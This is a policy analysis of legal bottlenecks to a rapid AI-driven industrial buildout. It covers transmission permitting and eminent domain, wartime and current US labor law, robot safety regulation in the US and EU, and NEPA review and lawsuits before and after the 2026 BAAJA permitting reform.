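FERC wrote the rules for the revised power in Order 1977, issued in May 2024. The order set out how developers should treat landowners and kept the requirement that a state have a developer's application for a year before the federal process could begin. The Energy Department still had to designate the corridors, and that spring it proposed ten, including one through Missouri. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the program a "power grab" and opposed nominees to FERC over it, according to Axios' *New wrinkle emerges in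 electricity transmission permitting debate* (2024). In December the department cut the list to three and dropped the Missouri corridor. Nearly twenty years after Congress created the backstop, FERC had not issued any permits under it.

BAAJA removes the corridor requirement. The National Law Review (2026) reports that FERC must now permit qualifying interstate lines once they meet certain conditions on state action and the public interest. According to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026), which analyzes the bill as senators introduced it, the Energy Department would keep a role in designating regions, but for public financing.

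States still go first. The original bill would have let some state and federal proceedings run at the same time, but an amendment of 7 November gave states a year to act before the backstop takes effect (Hayes 2026, *America Needs Permitting Reform, Not a Federal Power Grab*). Accounts differ on when developers can then use the backstop. St. John says it applies when a state has failed to decide within a year, while PJ Media's *Wisconsin Could Reject a Power Line, but Washington Could Still Approve It* (2026) says that a developer could also apply after a refusal. The second reading fits the 2021 law better.

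If a state uses its full year and FERC then needs the two years BAAJA allows for a long environmental study, the developer waits about three years before it can condemn any land, even without other delays. That is much faster than Missouri's record with Grain Belt Express, but Groves had his land in Tennessee within weeks.

Hayes objects that the "public interest" test is too elastic. One administration could use it to promote data centers and the next to push lines for wind and solar power, so he would require proof of a reliability need. His concern is about who decides, but an elastic test can also affect speed, because a developer whose project spans two administrations can't be sure the second will see the public interest as the first did.

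Unlike the gas law, the backstop also excludes state land from condemnation, unless BAAJA changed the earlier statute. That statute's text, as reproduced on omb.report, let the holder of a federal permit condemn private land but not property owned by the United States or a state. If the exclusion remains, a state that opposes a line can still refuse to let it cross state land, and routes in the West often cross a lot of it.

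### One site or a long corridor

An AI developer rarely needs eminent domain to get a site. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin data center occupies 315 acres, and a company that can't buy one tract of that size can buy another, though price, zoning or neighbors can still stop it. Finding enough land is harder if the site also has to generate its own solar power. Solar farms need roughly five acres or more per megawatt of capacity and produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady gigawatt takes about 20,000 acres. That is a third of the area of Oak Ridge, but a developer can spread the panels over several places and often lease the land instead of buying it.

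A developer building along a long corridor, unlike one building on a single site, needs hundreds of owners to agree, can be refused by any state on the route, and may be unable to condemn public land. Pipelines that supply gas to on-site generators run through the land of as many owners, but federal law has long allowed condemnation for those that cross state lines.

Developers can reduce the difficulty by following established routes. PJ Media reports that up to 95% of MariBell, a proposed line of about 140 miles from Minnesota to Wisconsin, could use existing corridors. According to the National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), BAAJA exempts many upgrades in such corridors, and some adjacent work within a quarter of a mile, from federal environmental and historic review. But the exemption doesn't give developers new land rights, and an old easement may not cover a bigger line.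 Farmers along the MariBell route still want to know where the towers will stand and what will happen to their drainage.

Power lines can face opposition even when they follow existing corridors. New England Clean Energy Connect, a 145-mile line through Maine, mostly followed one, but Maine voters passed a referendum against it in 2021. Construction stopped for well over a year while the courts decided whether the vote could apply to a line already under construction. *Why Permitting Reform Is So Important* (mestes, 2026) reports that the line entered service in 2026, four years late, at a cost of $1.65 billion instead of $950 million.

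The easiest solution for a data center is to build where power is already available, as Groves did. This works as long as such places have electricity to spare, and each large new data center uses up some of it.

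## Labor conscription, labor law and robot safety rules

Once a builder has a site, it needs people to build and run the plant. During the war, the United States drafted men for the armed forces but never gained the power to assign civilians to jobs, so officials steered workers indirectly, mostly by threatening to draft men who did the wrong kind of work. Peacetime builders can't use that threat, so they rely on pay. If robots become good enough, builders could use them in place of workers they can't hire, and machine safety rules would then matter more than labor law.

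Pay was the main influence on where people worked in wartime too. About 7 million people joined the American labor market between the summers of 1940 and 1943, according to *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history. The number of women in the labor force rose from 13.8 million to 18.7 million, and the average factory week rose from 37.3 hours to 45.3. Government recruiters brought in few of these workers. Most came because war plants paid much better, because employers opened jobs to women, or because men of draft age felt pressure to do war work.

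### "Work or fight"

About 6,500 local boards decided whom to draft. They could defer a man for his job or because he had a family to support. The War Manpower Commission, which Roosevelt created in April 1942 to coordinate the supply of workers, wanted the boards to base deferments mainly on the job. In February 1943 the draft authorities, who were then part of the Commission, listed "nondeferrable" occupations, mostly in luxury manufacturing and services. Examples in TIME's *MANPOWER* include newsboys, doormen and whiskey makers. Men who did not leave these jobs by 1 April would lose their deferments even if they had children.

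Officials planned to keep lengthening the list to push more fathers into war plants. Congress objected strongly, and the government withdrew the order that December. Many boards also avoided drafting fathers. Officials expected to induct about 500,000 fathers in the last three months of 1943 but got about 100,000, partly because boards called up men with war jobs instead.

Farm workers got the most protection from the draft. In November 1942 Congress told draft boards to defer essential farm workers, and by September 1943 the boards had deferred about 2.1 million, equal to 47% of the men aged 18 to 44 who had worked in farming in 1940. The figure for all other industries was 7%. In early 1944 the Army asked for younger men, and the boards began drafting workers under 26 whom war plants relied on. Employers protested, and the government agreed to protect 40,000 key men in that age group. The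 draft therefore pushed some workers into factories and took skilled workers out, and its net effect on production is unclear.

The United States came closest to labor conscription with a December 1944 rule on "job-jumping". A man who quit his job without his draft board's consent could lose his occupational deferment, and the Army agreed to take such men even if they failed its physical standards. It had inducted about 45,000 of them by June 1945. After a short time in camp, most could return to their old jobs as reservists, and few declined.

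### Limits on changing jobs

Workers quit often because other employers wanted them. According to *Mobilizing Labor*, another chapter of the official history, monthly quits in manufacturing rose from 0.66 per hundred employees in January 1940 to 4.45 in January 1943 and peaked at 6.29 that September. Boeing's Seattle plant hired 250,000 people between June 1940 and June 1943 but had 39,000 employees at the end of that period.

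The Commission responded with the "certificate of availability", but turnover on the Pacific coast did not fall. Employers in essential industries agreed not to hire anyone from another essential employer without a certificate from that employer or the public employment service. A worker whose boss refused could get himself fired or ask the employment service, which rarely said no. In November 1943 it turned down 2.3% of requests in the San Francisco Bay area, 4.6% in San Diego and 8.3% in Los Angeles.

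A stricter program began there in September 1943, after the War Department warned that a labor shortage had put airplane production seriously behind schedule. Committees ranked plants by urgency and capped how many people each could employ, and local offices sent job seekers to the highest-ranked plants first. The caps led employers to lower their exaggerated estimates of how many workers they needed. The military also placed many new contracts in other regions, which *Allocating Labor Supply* calls the program's most important effect. The government had also got its best results with the oversized supply programs of 1942 by changing its own orders.

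In early 1945 the Commission tried to force some transfers by lowering the caps on less essential plants. The program collapsed in its test case, New Bedford, Massachusetts, because wages and conditions in the essential plants were too poor to attract workers and the Commission had no power to improve them.

### Wage limits and the no-strike pledge

The 12 employers and 12 union officials whom Roosevelt called to Washington in December 1941 agreed to a no-strike pledge but deadlocked over the union shop, a rule that makes everyone in a workplace join the union. Roosevelt accepted the points they had agreed on and gave the National War Labor Board the power to impose terms, a power neither side had proposed.

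In July 1942 the board had to decide on a pay claim from workers at the "Little Steel" companies, which were smaller than the industry leader, US Steel. Living costs had risen about 15% between January 1941 and May 1942, so it allowed hourly pay to rise by up to 15% above its level of January 1941:

$$w_{\max} = 1.15 \times w_{\text{Jan 1941}}$$

Workers who had earned 80 cents an hour in January 1941 could go up to 92 cents. If their pay had already risen to 86 cents, they could get 6 cents more, and if it had risen to 95 cents, they got nothing. The board kept the 15% limit until the end of the war, although prices continued to rise. It allowed exceptions for very low pay and for unfair gaps between plants, and it was fairly generous with night-shift premiums, incentive pay and paid vacations.

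From October 1942 employers also needed the board's approval for most voluntary raises. A war plant short of welders could not just offer more money, as a data center builder can today, and the board would raise wages to attract workers only in critical cases. Wage control added legal friction to higher pay, the one method that had moved millions of people into war work. It did limited damage because munitions plants already paid much more than other employers when the limits began.

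### The coal strikes and the failed labor draft

The pledge reduced strikes but did not end them. The time lost to strikes was 0.32% of available working time in 1941, 0.05% in 1942 and 0.15% in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1943* (1944). Over 69% of the days lost in 1943 were in coal mining, where the United Mine Workers wanted a raise and pay for the time miners spent traveling underground. About 500,000 miners stopped work, and Roosevelt seized the mines in May. The Interior Department told the operators of some 4,750 mining businesses to carry on as managers for the government, according to Hancock's *You Can't Dig Coal With Bayonets*.

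The miners struck twice more in June and again in November. Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act that June, and Time reported that the first people charged under it were 30 local union officers and members, not the union's president, John L. Lewis. In August a court gave 27 miners suspended sentences and probation. In November the government agreed to a contract with higher pay and travel pay, which raised weekly earnings without openly breaking the Little Steel limit. Hancock reports a loss of about 39 million tons of soft coal from the stoppages, or roughly 7% of that year's output.

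The new law also let workers in war plants strike legally after 30 days' notice and a government-run vote. Roosevelt had vetoed the law partly because he thought it would encourage strikes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Most strikers ignored the procedure, and only 34 of the 1,919 strikes in the second half of 1943 followed such a vote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the Labor Board's delay in ruling on a dispute was a major cause of at least 300 strikes that year.

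Roosevelt's requests for a national service law ran into opposition from unions and most business groups, who called it forced labor. Even the War Manpower Commission resisted the bills that reached Congress, because they would have put draft boards in charge of the system. In February 1945 the House passed a bill to freeze men of draft age in essential jobs and assign others to such jobs. The Senate preferred a milder version. Congress rejected a compromise, and the war in Europe ended before the two houses could agree on another. According to the official history, some version would probably have passed if the war had lasted three more months. It also concludes that Congress was able to refuse because labor shortages never held back production enough to force a decision.

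### Britain's direct controls

Britain imposed labor controls that the United States would not. Its Essential Work Order of March 1941 covered plants that the Ministry of Labour listed as essential. Commercial Motor explained that workers there could not quit without permission from a government officer, and employers could not fire them except for serious misconduct. Employers also had to pay a guaranteed wage and look after workers' welfare. From October 1941 regional officials could authorize prosecutions of workers who broke the rules, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The Ministry of Labour Gazette (1942) reported tighter rules against absence and lateness the following spring.

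Britain also conscripted women. According to the UK Parliament's *National Service Act 1941*, the act first applied to unmarried women and childless widows between 20 and 30, and the government later widened it. From December 1943 the minister of labor, Ernest Bevin, sent about one in ten young conscripts to the coal mines instead of the armed forces. Officials drew a digit, and men whose registration numbers ended in it had to go. Nearly 48,000 men, including volunteers, served as "Bevin Boys".

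These powers were broad, but a 1942 comparison from the Social Security Administration found that Britain limited its labor controls to industries essential to armament, while Germany had extended them to the whole economy. Britain also struggled to compel miners to work. In January 1942 the government prosecuted more than a thousand strikers at Betteshanger colliery in Kent and jailed three union officials. The men stayed on strike until they won concessions. The government released the officials, and most of the strikers never paid their fines.

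Bevin had spent his career as a union leader, and the order bound employers as well as workers, which probably made compulsion easier for unions to accept. The American bills put most of the obligations on workers. Britain was also shorter of labor. The comparison does not show whether British controls raised output, because they came with so many other measures, but the United States showed that a country with large reserves of workers could do without them.

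### What binds a builder in peacetime

An American worker today can quit at any time, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, prevents the government from banning quitting outright. Most private-sector workers can also strike. Builders of large projects often guard against strikes by signing a project labor agreement, in which the unions promise not to strike in return for fixed pay and conditions. The agreement is a private version of the wartime no-strike pledge, covering one site until construction ends.

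The Davis–Bacon Act of 1931 sets minimum pay on federally funded construction, usually at the locally prevailing rate for each trade. It normally doesn't cover privately funded data centers, but a federal loan can bring a power project under it. The act raises costs and requires weekly payroll reports, but it adds little time, particularly when builders are already offering more than the local rate to get workers.

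Licensing has more effect on speed. Many states and cities require electricians and plumbers to hold a license, which typically takes four or five years of apprenticeship. In the early 1940s, employers coped with a shortage of skilled metalworkers by splitting their jobs into simple tasks and promoting half-trained people quickly. Electrical contractors can do some of this, since apprentices can work under supervision, but the law limits how far they can go. Licenses from one state are often not valid in another, so a builder can't always solve a shortage by bringing in a crew from out of state.

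Foreign specialists need the right visa. On 4 September 2025, federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia, and detained 475 people. More than 300 were South Korean, and many were there to install and start up equipment. Officials said the workers had overstayed or had entered on visas or waivers that did not permit the work, but lawyers for some of them disputed this. The rules were easy to get wrong because a business visitor may install machinery that a foreign company has sold to an American buyer but may not do construction work.

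South Korea flew most of its citizens home a week later, and Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two to three months. The state government supported the project and had already assembled the site. But the raid removed workers with rare skills when the plant could not progress without them, so a problem with a few hundred visas could delay the whole project. The two governments later confirmed that business visitors could install, service and repair equipment for such projects. Clearer guidance before the raid might have avoided much of the delay.

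### A tenfold gain from directing people

In the first stage of the industrial explosion as Forethought describes it, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three factors:

$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12 \approx 10$$

The first factor comes from making the average manual worker nearly as productive as the best. AI would watch people work through cameras and microphones and coach them in real time. The second comes from managing the average firm as well as the top firms are managed. The third comes from doubling the number of manual workers, as AI takes over office jobs and office workers switch to physical work. The note gives little support for this last factor beyond the claim that the gain "could easily be another 2X".

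American construction and manufacturing employ about 21 million people, so doubling their workforce would take another 21 million, about an eighth of today's labor force. During World War II, the 7 million people who joined the labor market between 1940 and 1943 were a similar share of the labor force at the time, and millions more changed jobs. This rough comparison suggests that high pay alone might be enough to recruit the workers, if the change took several years. But they would also need machines and buildings, and in wartime the government paid for most of those.

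Licensing would slow some workers' move into manual jobs. A former accountant with an AI coach might learn to wire a switchboard in weeks, but the coaching would not give her a license. If such rules held the growth in manual workers to 20%, the same multiplication would give about 7 instead of 12. The loss would be larger if a shortage of licensed workers held up everything else.

The first factor also depends on whether someone can change how people work. In 1943 the War Manpower Commission tried to send consultants into West Coast plants to advise on better use of labor. Managers and military buyers objected, and the consultants could not get into the largest plants. An employer that buys its own AI system already has access to the workplace, but its workers may object to constant monitoring. American labor regulators have held that a unionized employer must bargain before it installs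 hidden cameras, and a system that records every movement would raise the same issue.

Forethought's calculation leaves out longer hours. American law sets no limit on adult hours in most jobs and only requires extra pay after 40 hours a week. A repeat of the wartime increase from 37.3 to 45.3 hours a week would therefore add about 21% to hours worked with no change in the law, though tired workers would produce less in the extra hours.

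### Robots and machine safety law

Robots don't quit, strike or need visas. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Each month that a safety rule kept the robot idle would cost its owner about $22,000, so owners would have strong reasons to avoid or shorten any approval process.

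In the United States, an employer can generally install a robot and switch it on without waiting for approval. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect their employees from serious recognized hazards, and federal rules require guards on machines and a procedure for cutting their power during repairs. The agency that enforces the act has no detailed standard for robots, and inspectors may visit only later, often after an accident. The law therefore causes little delay before a robot starts work, but an injury can bring fines, lawsuits and a stopped production line.

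Much of the detail in robot safety rules comes from ISO 10218, an international standard that is voluntary in the United States. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including fences, sensors and the task the robot performs. A major revision in 2025 incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, such as limits on how hard a robot may press against a person. Customers and insurers often expect compliance, and inspectors can cite such standards as evidence that a hazard was well known.

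These rules suit robot arms bolted to a floor, which engineers can usually make safe by stopping the motor. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. In 2025 an ISO committee was still drafting a separate standard for robots that must actively balance. Until it is published, the simplest way to use walking robots is to keep people away from them, which gives up much of the advantage of a robot that can work in spaces designed for humans.

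The European Union regulates machines before they go into use. Its Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, deals directly with AI and autonomous mobile machines (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Manufacturers must assess the risks and show that the design meets health and safety requirements. They can usually do this themselves, but an outside body must check some safety functions that rely on machine learning. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a closed-off zone or detect people and obstacles, and a human supervisor must be able to stop it remotely.

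A robot with an AI vision system that detects people could also fall under the EU's AI Act, and EUROGIP describes the risk of overlap between the two laws. A 2026 amendment changed how they interact. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers will temporarily be able to rely on standards written for the AI Act, and they must still assess risks against current technical standards until harmonized standards exist. The AI Act's high-risk rules on AI that is part of a product will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU.

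Manufacturers worry more about uncertainty than about the tests. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint position of industry groups, warned that authorities might interpret some requirements differently because they have to align with other new laws.

European approval mainly covers a robot's design, so a company that has assessed one robot can build 100,000 identical ones without a new assessment. A substantial modification that creates new hazards does require one, even if only the software changes. The rules would therefore slow a factory that keeps redesigning its robots more than one that copies a single design. This difference matters for forecasts of an accelerating industrial explosion, which rely on constant improvement.

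Materials and robots also have to travel. In the United States, federal rules cover how vehicles are built, while states decide who may operate them on public roads. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when California did not allow heavy driverless trucks. Federal law has also long limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exemptions a year for vehicles that don't meet the design standards, such as those without a steering wheel. Private sites are much easier to operate on, and mining companies have run driverless haul trucks on theirs since 2008.

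### A plant with no workers

Many labor and safety rules protect the people who work in a plant, and some of them would stop applying if nobody did.

| Rules | In a plant with no workers |
|---|---|
| Pay, hours, union bargaining and strikes | Fall away inside the plant, but still cover construction and repair crews. |
| US workplace safety | Applies whenever an employee or contractor goes in. |
| EU machinery safety | Remains, even for machines a company builds for its own use, but a closed-off zone makes it easier to comply. |
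| Fire and building codes | Remain, partly to protect firefighters and neighbors. |
| Rules on dangerous chemicals | Remain where an accident could harm people outside. |
| Road rules | Remain for every delivery on a public road. |

Repairs are the main difficulty on the factory floor. If technicians need to spend two hours a day inside and the whole plant has to stop while they work, it loses about 8% of its output. If engineers instead divide the plant into ten zones that can run independently, spread the repairs evenly among them and stop only the zone where someone is working, the loss falls below 1%. Safety law would then hardly slow production, though it would still influence the layout.

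Binder argues that a few tasks which machines can't do would not hold back growth for long. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The same reasoning applies when the law reserves a task for humans, but only if the freed workers can legally do it. An unemployed machine operator can't certify electrical work, so a licensing rule could limit production long before it had grown twentyfold.

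Workers can also protect jobs by contract. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their 2025 contract bars fully automated terminals for six years. A company that builds a plant with no employees could still have to import its machines through a port where workers can strike.

The first robot factories would get the least relief from labor law, because people would have to build them. Electricians would wire them under state licensing rules, foreign engineers would need visas to install the equipment, and any of these workers could leave for a better offer. Labor law would slow construction less once robots could do that work too.

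## Environmental review and lawsuits under US federal law

A plant that robots build and run still needs federal permits if it uses federal land, fills a wetland or threatens a protected species. NEPA and several other laws that now affect such projects did not exist during World War II, so the government had no need to suspend them. Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of most suits against federal agencies, in 1946. The National Historic Preservation Act followed in 1966, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The government did set aside some older laws during the war. In March 1942, for example, Roosevelt approved a procedure for postponing antitrust cases that would hinder war production.

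The wartime reactors at Hanford were built without environmental review. They returned their cooling water to the Columbia River, and the government has been cleaning up the site since 1989.

### One project under the old rules

Suppose a company wants to build a solar farm on 4,000 acres of federal land in the California desert, to supply a data center on private land nearby. The farm would produce about 200 megawatts on average. The data center may need no federal permit at all. But the solar farm needs the Bureau of Land Management's permission to use the land, and that approval brings in NEPA. In early 2023 the process worked like this:

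1. The bureau decides whether its approval is a "major federal action", the phrase in NEPA that triggers a review. Handing over 4,000 acres clearly is.
2. It looks for a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has already found to have no significant effect, such as replacing poles on an existing line. Most federal actions go no further, but a large solar farm doesn't qualify.
3. If the bureau is unsure whether the effects are significant, it writes an environmental assessment (EA), the short form of study. Here the desert tortoise, a threatened species, lives on the site, so the bureau goes straight to an environmental impact statement (EIS), the long form.
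4. It publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what the study should cover. According to a hearing memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), it then publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 45 days, publishes a final version and waits another 30 days.
5. Meanwhile the Fish and Wildlife Service gives its opinion on whether the farm would put the tortoise's survival at risk, and the bureau consults the state and Native American tribes about historic sites.
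6. The bureau signs a record of decision. NEPA does not dictate the outcome, so the bureau can approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm honestly. Other laws usually govern the approval itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. In this case it is the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976.
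7. Opponents have up to six years to sue in a federal district court. The judge does not hold a trial on whether the farm is a good idea, but reads the bureau's record and asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

If the judge finds that the bureau ignored a reasonable alternative site, the remedy matters more to the company than the verdict. A remand sends the decision back to the bureau for repair and can leave the permit in force. Vacatur cancels the permit until the bureau repairs the study and decides again. An injunction orders work to stop. Opponents can ask for a preliminary injunction at the start of the case if they will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm by waiting. Lawyers disagree about leaving a faulty permit in force. According to *D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate in Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2025), a post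 on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agencies often delay the repair when nothing depends on it.

### Why the documents grew

Judges reviewing an impact statement look mainly for what the agency left out, so an agency can lose a case over a missing chapter but not over an unnecessary one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), which campaigns for less regulation, complained of suits over "the most minor omissions" in statements that often run to thousands of pages. Opponents sue over less than 1% of all NEPA reviews but about 16% of impact statements, according to Carlton Fields' *Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews*, so officials who write impact statements have reason to expect a suit.

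An extra study saves time on average if

$$p \times D > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that leaving it out loses the case, $D$ is the delay a loss would cause, and $c$ is the time the study takes. Suppose a study of bird collisions takes one month, and omitting it carries a 5% chance that a court will cancel the permit, at a cost of 24 months. The expected loss is 1.2 months, so the study is worth doing even for an official who cares only about speed. If the chance is really 2%, the expected loss is about half a month and the study wastes time. But nobody can estimate such chances well. The official also gets the blame for a lost case, while the company pays for the extra month. Ten such studies done one after another add most of a year.

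It is hard to tell how much of the length comes from this caution, because large projects have many effects and agencies also use the statement to show that they have complied with other laws.

### New rules from 2023 to 2025

Reforms before 2023 had done little. The most significant was a voluntary fast track that Congress created in 2015 for certain projects, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026). In June 2023 Congress amended NEPA as part of a deal on the federal debt ceiling. It gave agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment and two years to complete an environmental impact statement, though they could extend both deadlines. It also limited most impact statements to 150 pages, excluding appendices. Minott, Fishman and Jacobs (2023) explain that the amendments also limited reviews to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and to alternatives that are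 technically and economically feasible.

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, wrote the detailed rules, relying on a 1977 executive order. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the council had no power to issue binding rules, as Axios' *Bombshell NEPA court ruling riles the Hill* (2024) reported. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in February 2025 and finalized the withdrawal in January 2026, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since the administration took office, and cites emergency procedures at the Interior Department that allow some energy and mining projects to be processed in under 28 days.

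Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*, found that the Interior Department was speeding up reviews except those for wind and solar power. The solar farm in the example could therefore have waited years, even without a lawsuit or a long review document, because the administration didn't want to approve it.

The Supreme Court made the largest change to lawsuits in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal rail regulator had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because it found that the study did not adequately cover the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Five of them held that courts should give agencies "substantial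 deference" on which effects to study and in how much depth. They also held that a flaw in the study need not cancel the approval unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

Appeals courts have mostly followed this lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*. One upheld a 2,500-acre logging project in Oregon and described its role in enforcing NEPA as limited, and another upheld a gas pipeline in Tennessee. By the time Congress took up BAAJA, a NEPA suit was already much less likely to stop a project than it had been in 2023.

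### What BAAJA changed

The Senate passed BAAJA by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House passed it on 1 December. The table compares its main rules on review and lawsuits with the rules it replaced.

| | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trigger | Actions under substantial federal control | Fewer actions; most loans and loan guarantees no longer count |
| Time for the study | One year for an EA and two for an EIS, which the agency could extend | The same limits, with extensions only if the developer agrees |
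| Time to sue | Usually six years | 150 days |
| Court | District court, then an appeal | Court of appeals |
| Who can sue over NEPA | People whom the decision harms, on any issue that someone raised in comments | People who allege "direct harm", generally on issues they raised themselves |
| Remedy for a faulty study | Remand, vacatur or injunction | Remand of up to 180 days, with the permit in force |
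| Later revocation | Depends on the law behind each permit | Generally barred once a private project has all its federal permits |

Under this narrower trigger, many repairs and upgrades to existing routes are exempt if they add no more than 20% to capacity. An agency can skip its own study if a state or tribal review "serves a similar function", a phrase that Congress did not define. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026) notes that 34 states have no environmental review law and might now pass one. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) lists FERC's backstop permits for power lines in national-interest corridors among the actions outside NEPA. If that reading is correct, a line that a state has blocked could skip the two-year study and get a federal permit in much less than three years.

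The new deadlines apply after the study, when permits from other agencies could still hold up a project. The lead agency has 45 days after an impact statement to sign its decision. Other federal agencies have 90 days if they took part in the review and 120 if they did not. Developers can sue to enforce these limits, although nuclear permits are exempt from some of them. Officials also face penalties for missing the deadline to publish a study. The bill senators introduced barred the head of a late agency from traveling more than 25 miles on official business, and Greenberg Traurig reports that the final text kept travel limits.

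Opponents now need a detailed comment on record before they can sue, but they have fewer chances to comment. The council's old rules required agencies to take comments on a draft impact statement. BAAJA requires comments only at the start, on the notice of intent, and for no more than 75 days. A group may therefore have to object before it has seen the study. That risk may be limited, since National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026) reports that the original bill applied the comment requirement only where the agency had circulated the statement for comment.

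BAAJA also protects permits from later administrations. For projects with a private sponsor and all their federal permits, agencies generally cannot revoke, suspend or reopen a permit that was in force on or after 6 November 2026. To do so, the agency has to prove that one of six exceptions applies. Five are fairly narrow and cover things like fraud, a serious violation or urgent new harm. The sixth covers action under "any applicable law or regulation", which could include almost anything an agency does. Suppose the solar company has spent $400 million on construction when the Interior Department suspends its permit. If a court finds bad faith, the company gets the permit back and is entitled to between $100 million and $200 million (25% to 50% of its spending), as well as its legal costs and some of the costs of delay.

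Developers who are still waiting for a permit have a separate remedy for "disparate treatment". The law lists 46 types of energy project, and a developer can sue if an agency denies its permit in bad faith, or delays it more than 60 days past a deadline, as part of a pattern of discrimination against the developer's type of project. The damages are 50% to 100% of the project's expected construction cost, so the developer of a $1 billion solar farm could win $500 million or more. Winning will be hard because, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), the developer must show an intentional and substantial rise in denials or delays compared with the previous ten years, and agencies do not consistently keep records of these.

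The changes to the Clean Water Act mostly limit the power of states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to block projects. If a project meets the procedural rules, a state can refuse to certify it only with clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable change would make it meet water quality requirements. A state that does not act within a year, or nine months for interstate power lines and certain gas projects, loses its right to decide. A rule that the EPA announced on 2 December stops states from restarting this period by asking a developer to withdraw and reapply. For new applications, the EPA can no longer veto a wetland permit after the Army Corps of Engineers has issued it. The Corps' general permits, which cover work with small effects, can now last ten years instead of five.

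Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026) describes a bill that would shorten the standard consultation under the Endangered Species Act from 90 days to 60. The wildlife agencies would then have until about day 100 to give their final opinion, down from 135 days or more. States could apply to take over some consultations. Common Dreams' *Congress Shouldn't Weaken the Endangered Species Act*, an opinion article, cites a study of 88,290 consultations in which formal ones took two months on average. Only two projects threatened a species' survival, and both could go ahead in modified form. If those averages still hold, the new limit would mainly help the minority of projects with very long consultations.

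### The solar farm under the new rules

The solar farm still needs federal land, so it still needs a NEPA study, and the tortoise probably still makes that an impact statement. The bureau has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete. If the two-year clock starts at that point, the longest schedule that the law allows without extensions is

$$30 + 730 + 90 + 150 = 1{,}000 \text{ days}$$

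The four terms are the completeness check, the impact statement, the remaining federal permits and the period for lawsuits. The company would have all its federal permits after 850 days, or about two years and four months. Five months later it would know whether anyone had sued. The company must do some of the work before the clock starts, because the application must now include a record of meetings with affected groups and a proposed statement of the project's purpose. Cox, Castle & Nicholson warn that local staff could still stall a project by deferring a decision.

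California's environmental law may already require a report on the same farm. If the bureau accepts that report in place of its own study, the company could avoid up to two years of federal work, but opponents would probably dispute whether the state review was similar enough.

Suppose a conservation group sues on day 950 and persuades the appeals court that the bureau ignored an alternative site. In 2023 a judge could have cancelled the permit when the farm was half built. Now the court gives the bureau up to 180 days to correct the study, and the company keeps building. The corrected study may not change what gets built, because the permit protections also make it harder for the bureau to revise the permit.

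The greatest time saving may come before any lawsuit, if developers stop delaying orders for fear of losing a permit. Cox, Castle & Nicholson points out that most challengers already sued early, but that the six-year filing limit left lenders uncertain long afterwards. With a 150-day limit and no vacatur for NEPA errors, developers can borrow and order sooner.

### Supporters and critics

Labor unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups supported BAAJA, CBS News reported. Its supporters argue that reviews took too long, that courts could undo a finished review years later, and that this hurt every kind of energy project. Senator Mike Lee, one of its Republican sponsors, said it "ends the era of perpetually stalled federal permitting", according to KSL's *Trump signs Sen. Mike Lee's permitting reform bill into law*. Democrats such as Senator Sheldon Whitehouse supported it to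 help clean energy, which needs new power lines. The government had also revoked permits it had already issued to wind developers.

Many environmental groups and tribes opposed the bill. Vladeck, a law professor who sits on the board of the environmental law organization Earthjustice, accepts in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* that reviews have often taken far too long and calls the case for the power line provisions serious. He objects that the bill reached the Senate floor without a hearing or committee report, limits courts' power over unlawful decisions, and makes one administration's permits hard for the next to undo. He adds that many of the best-known horror stories predate recent reforms.

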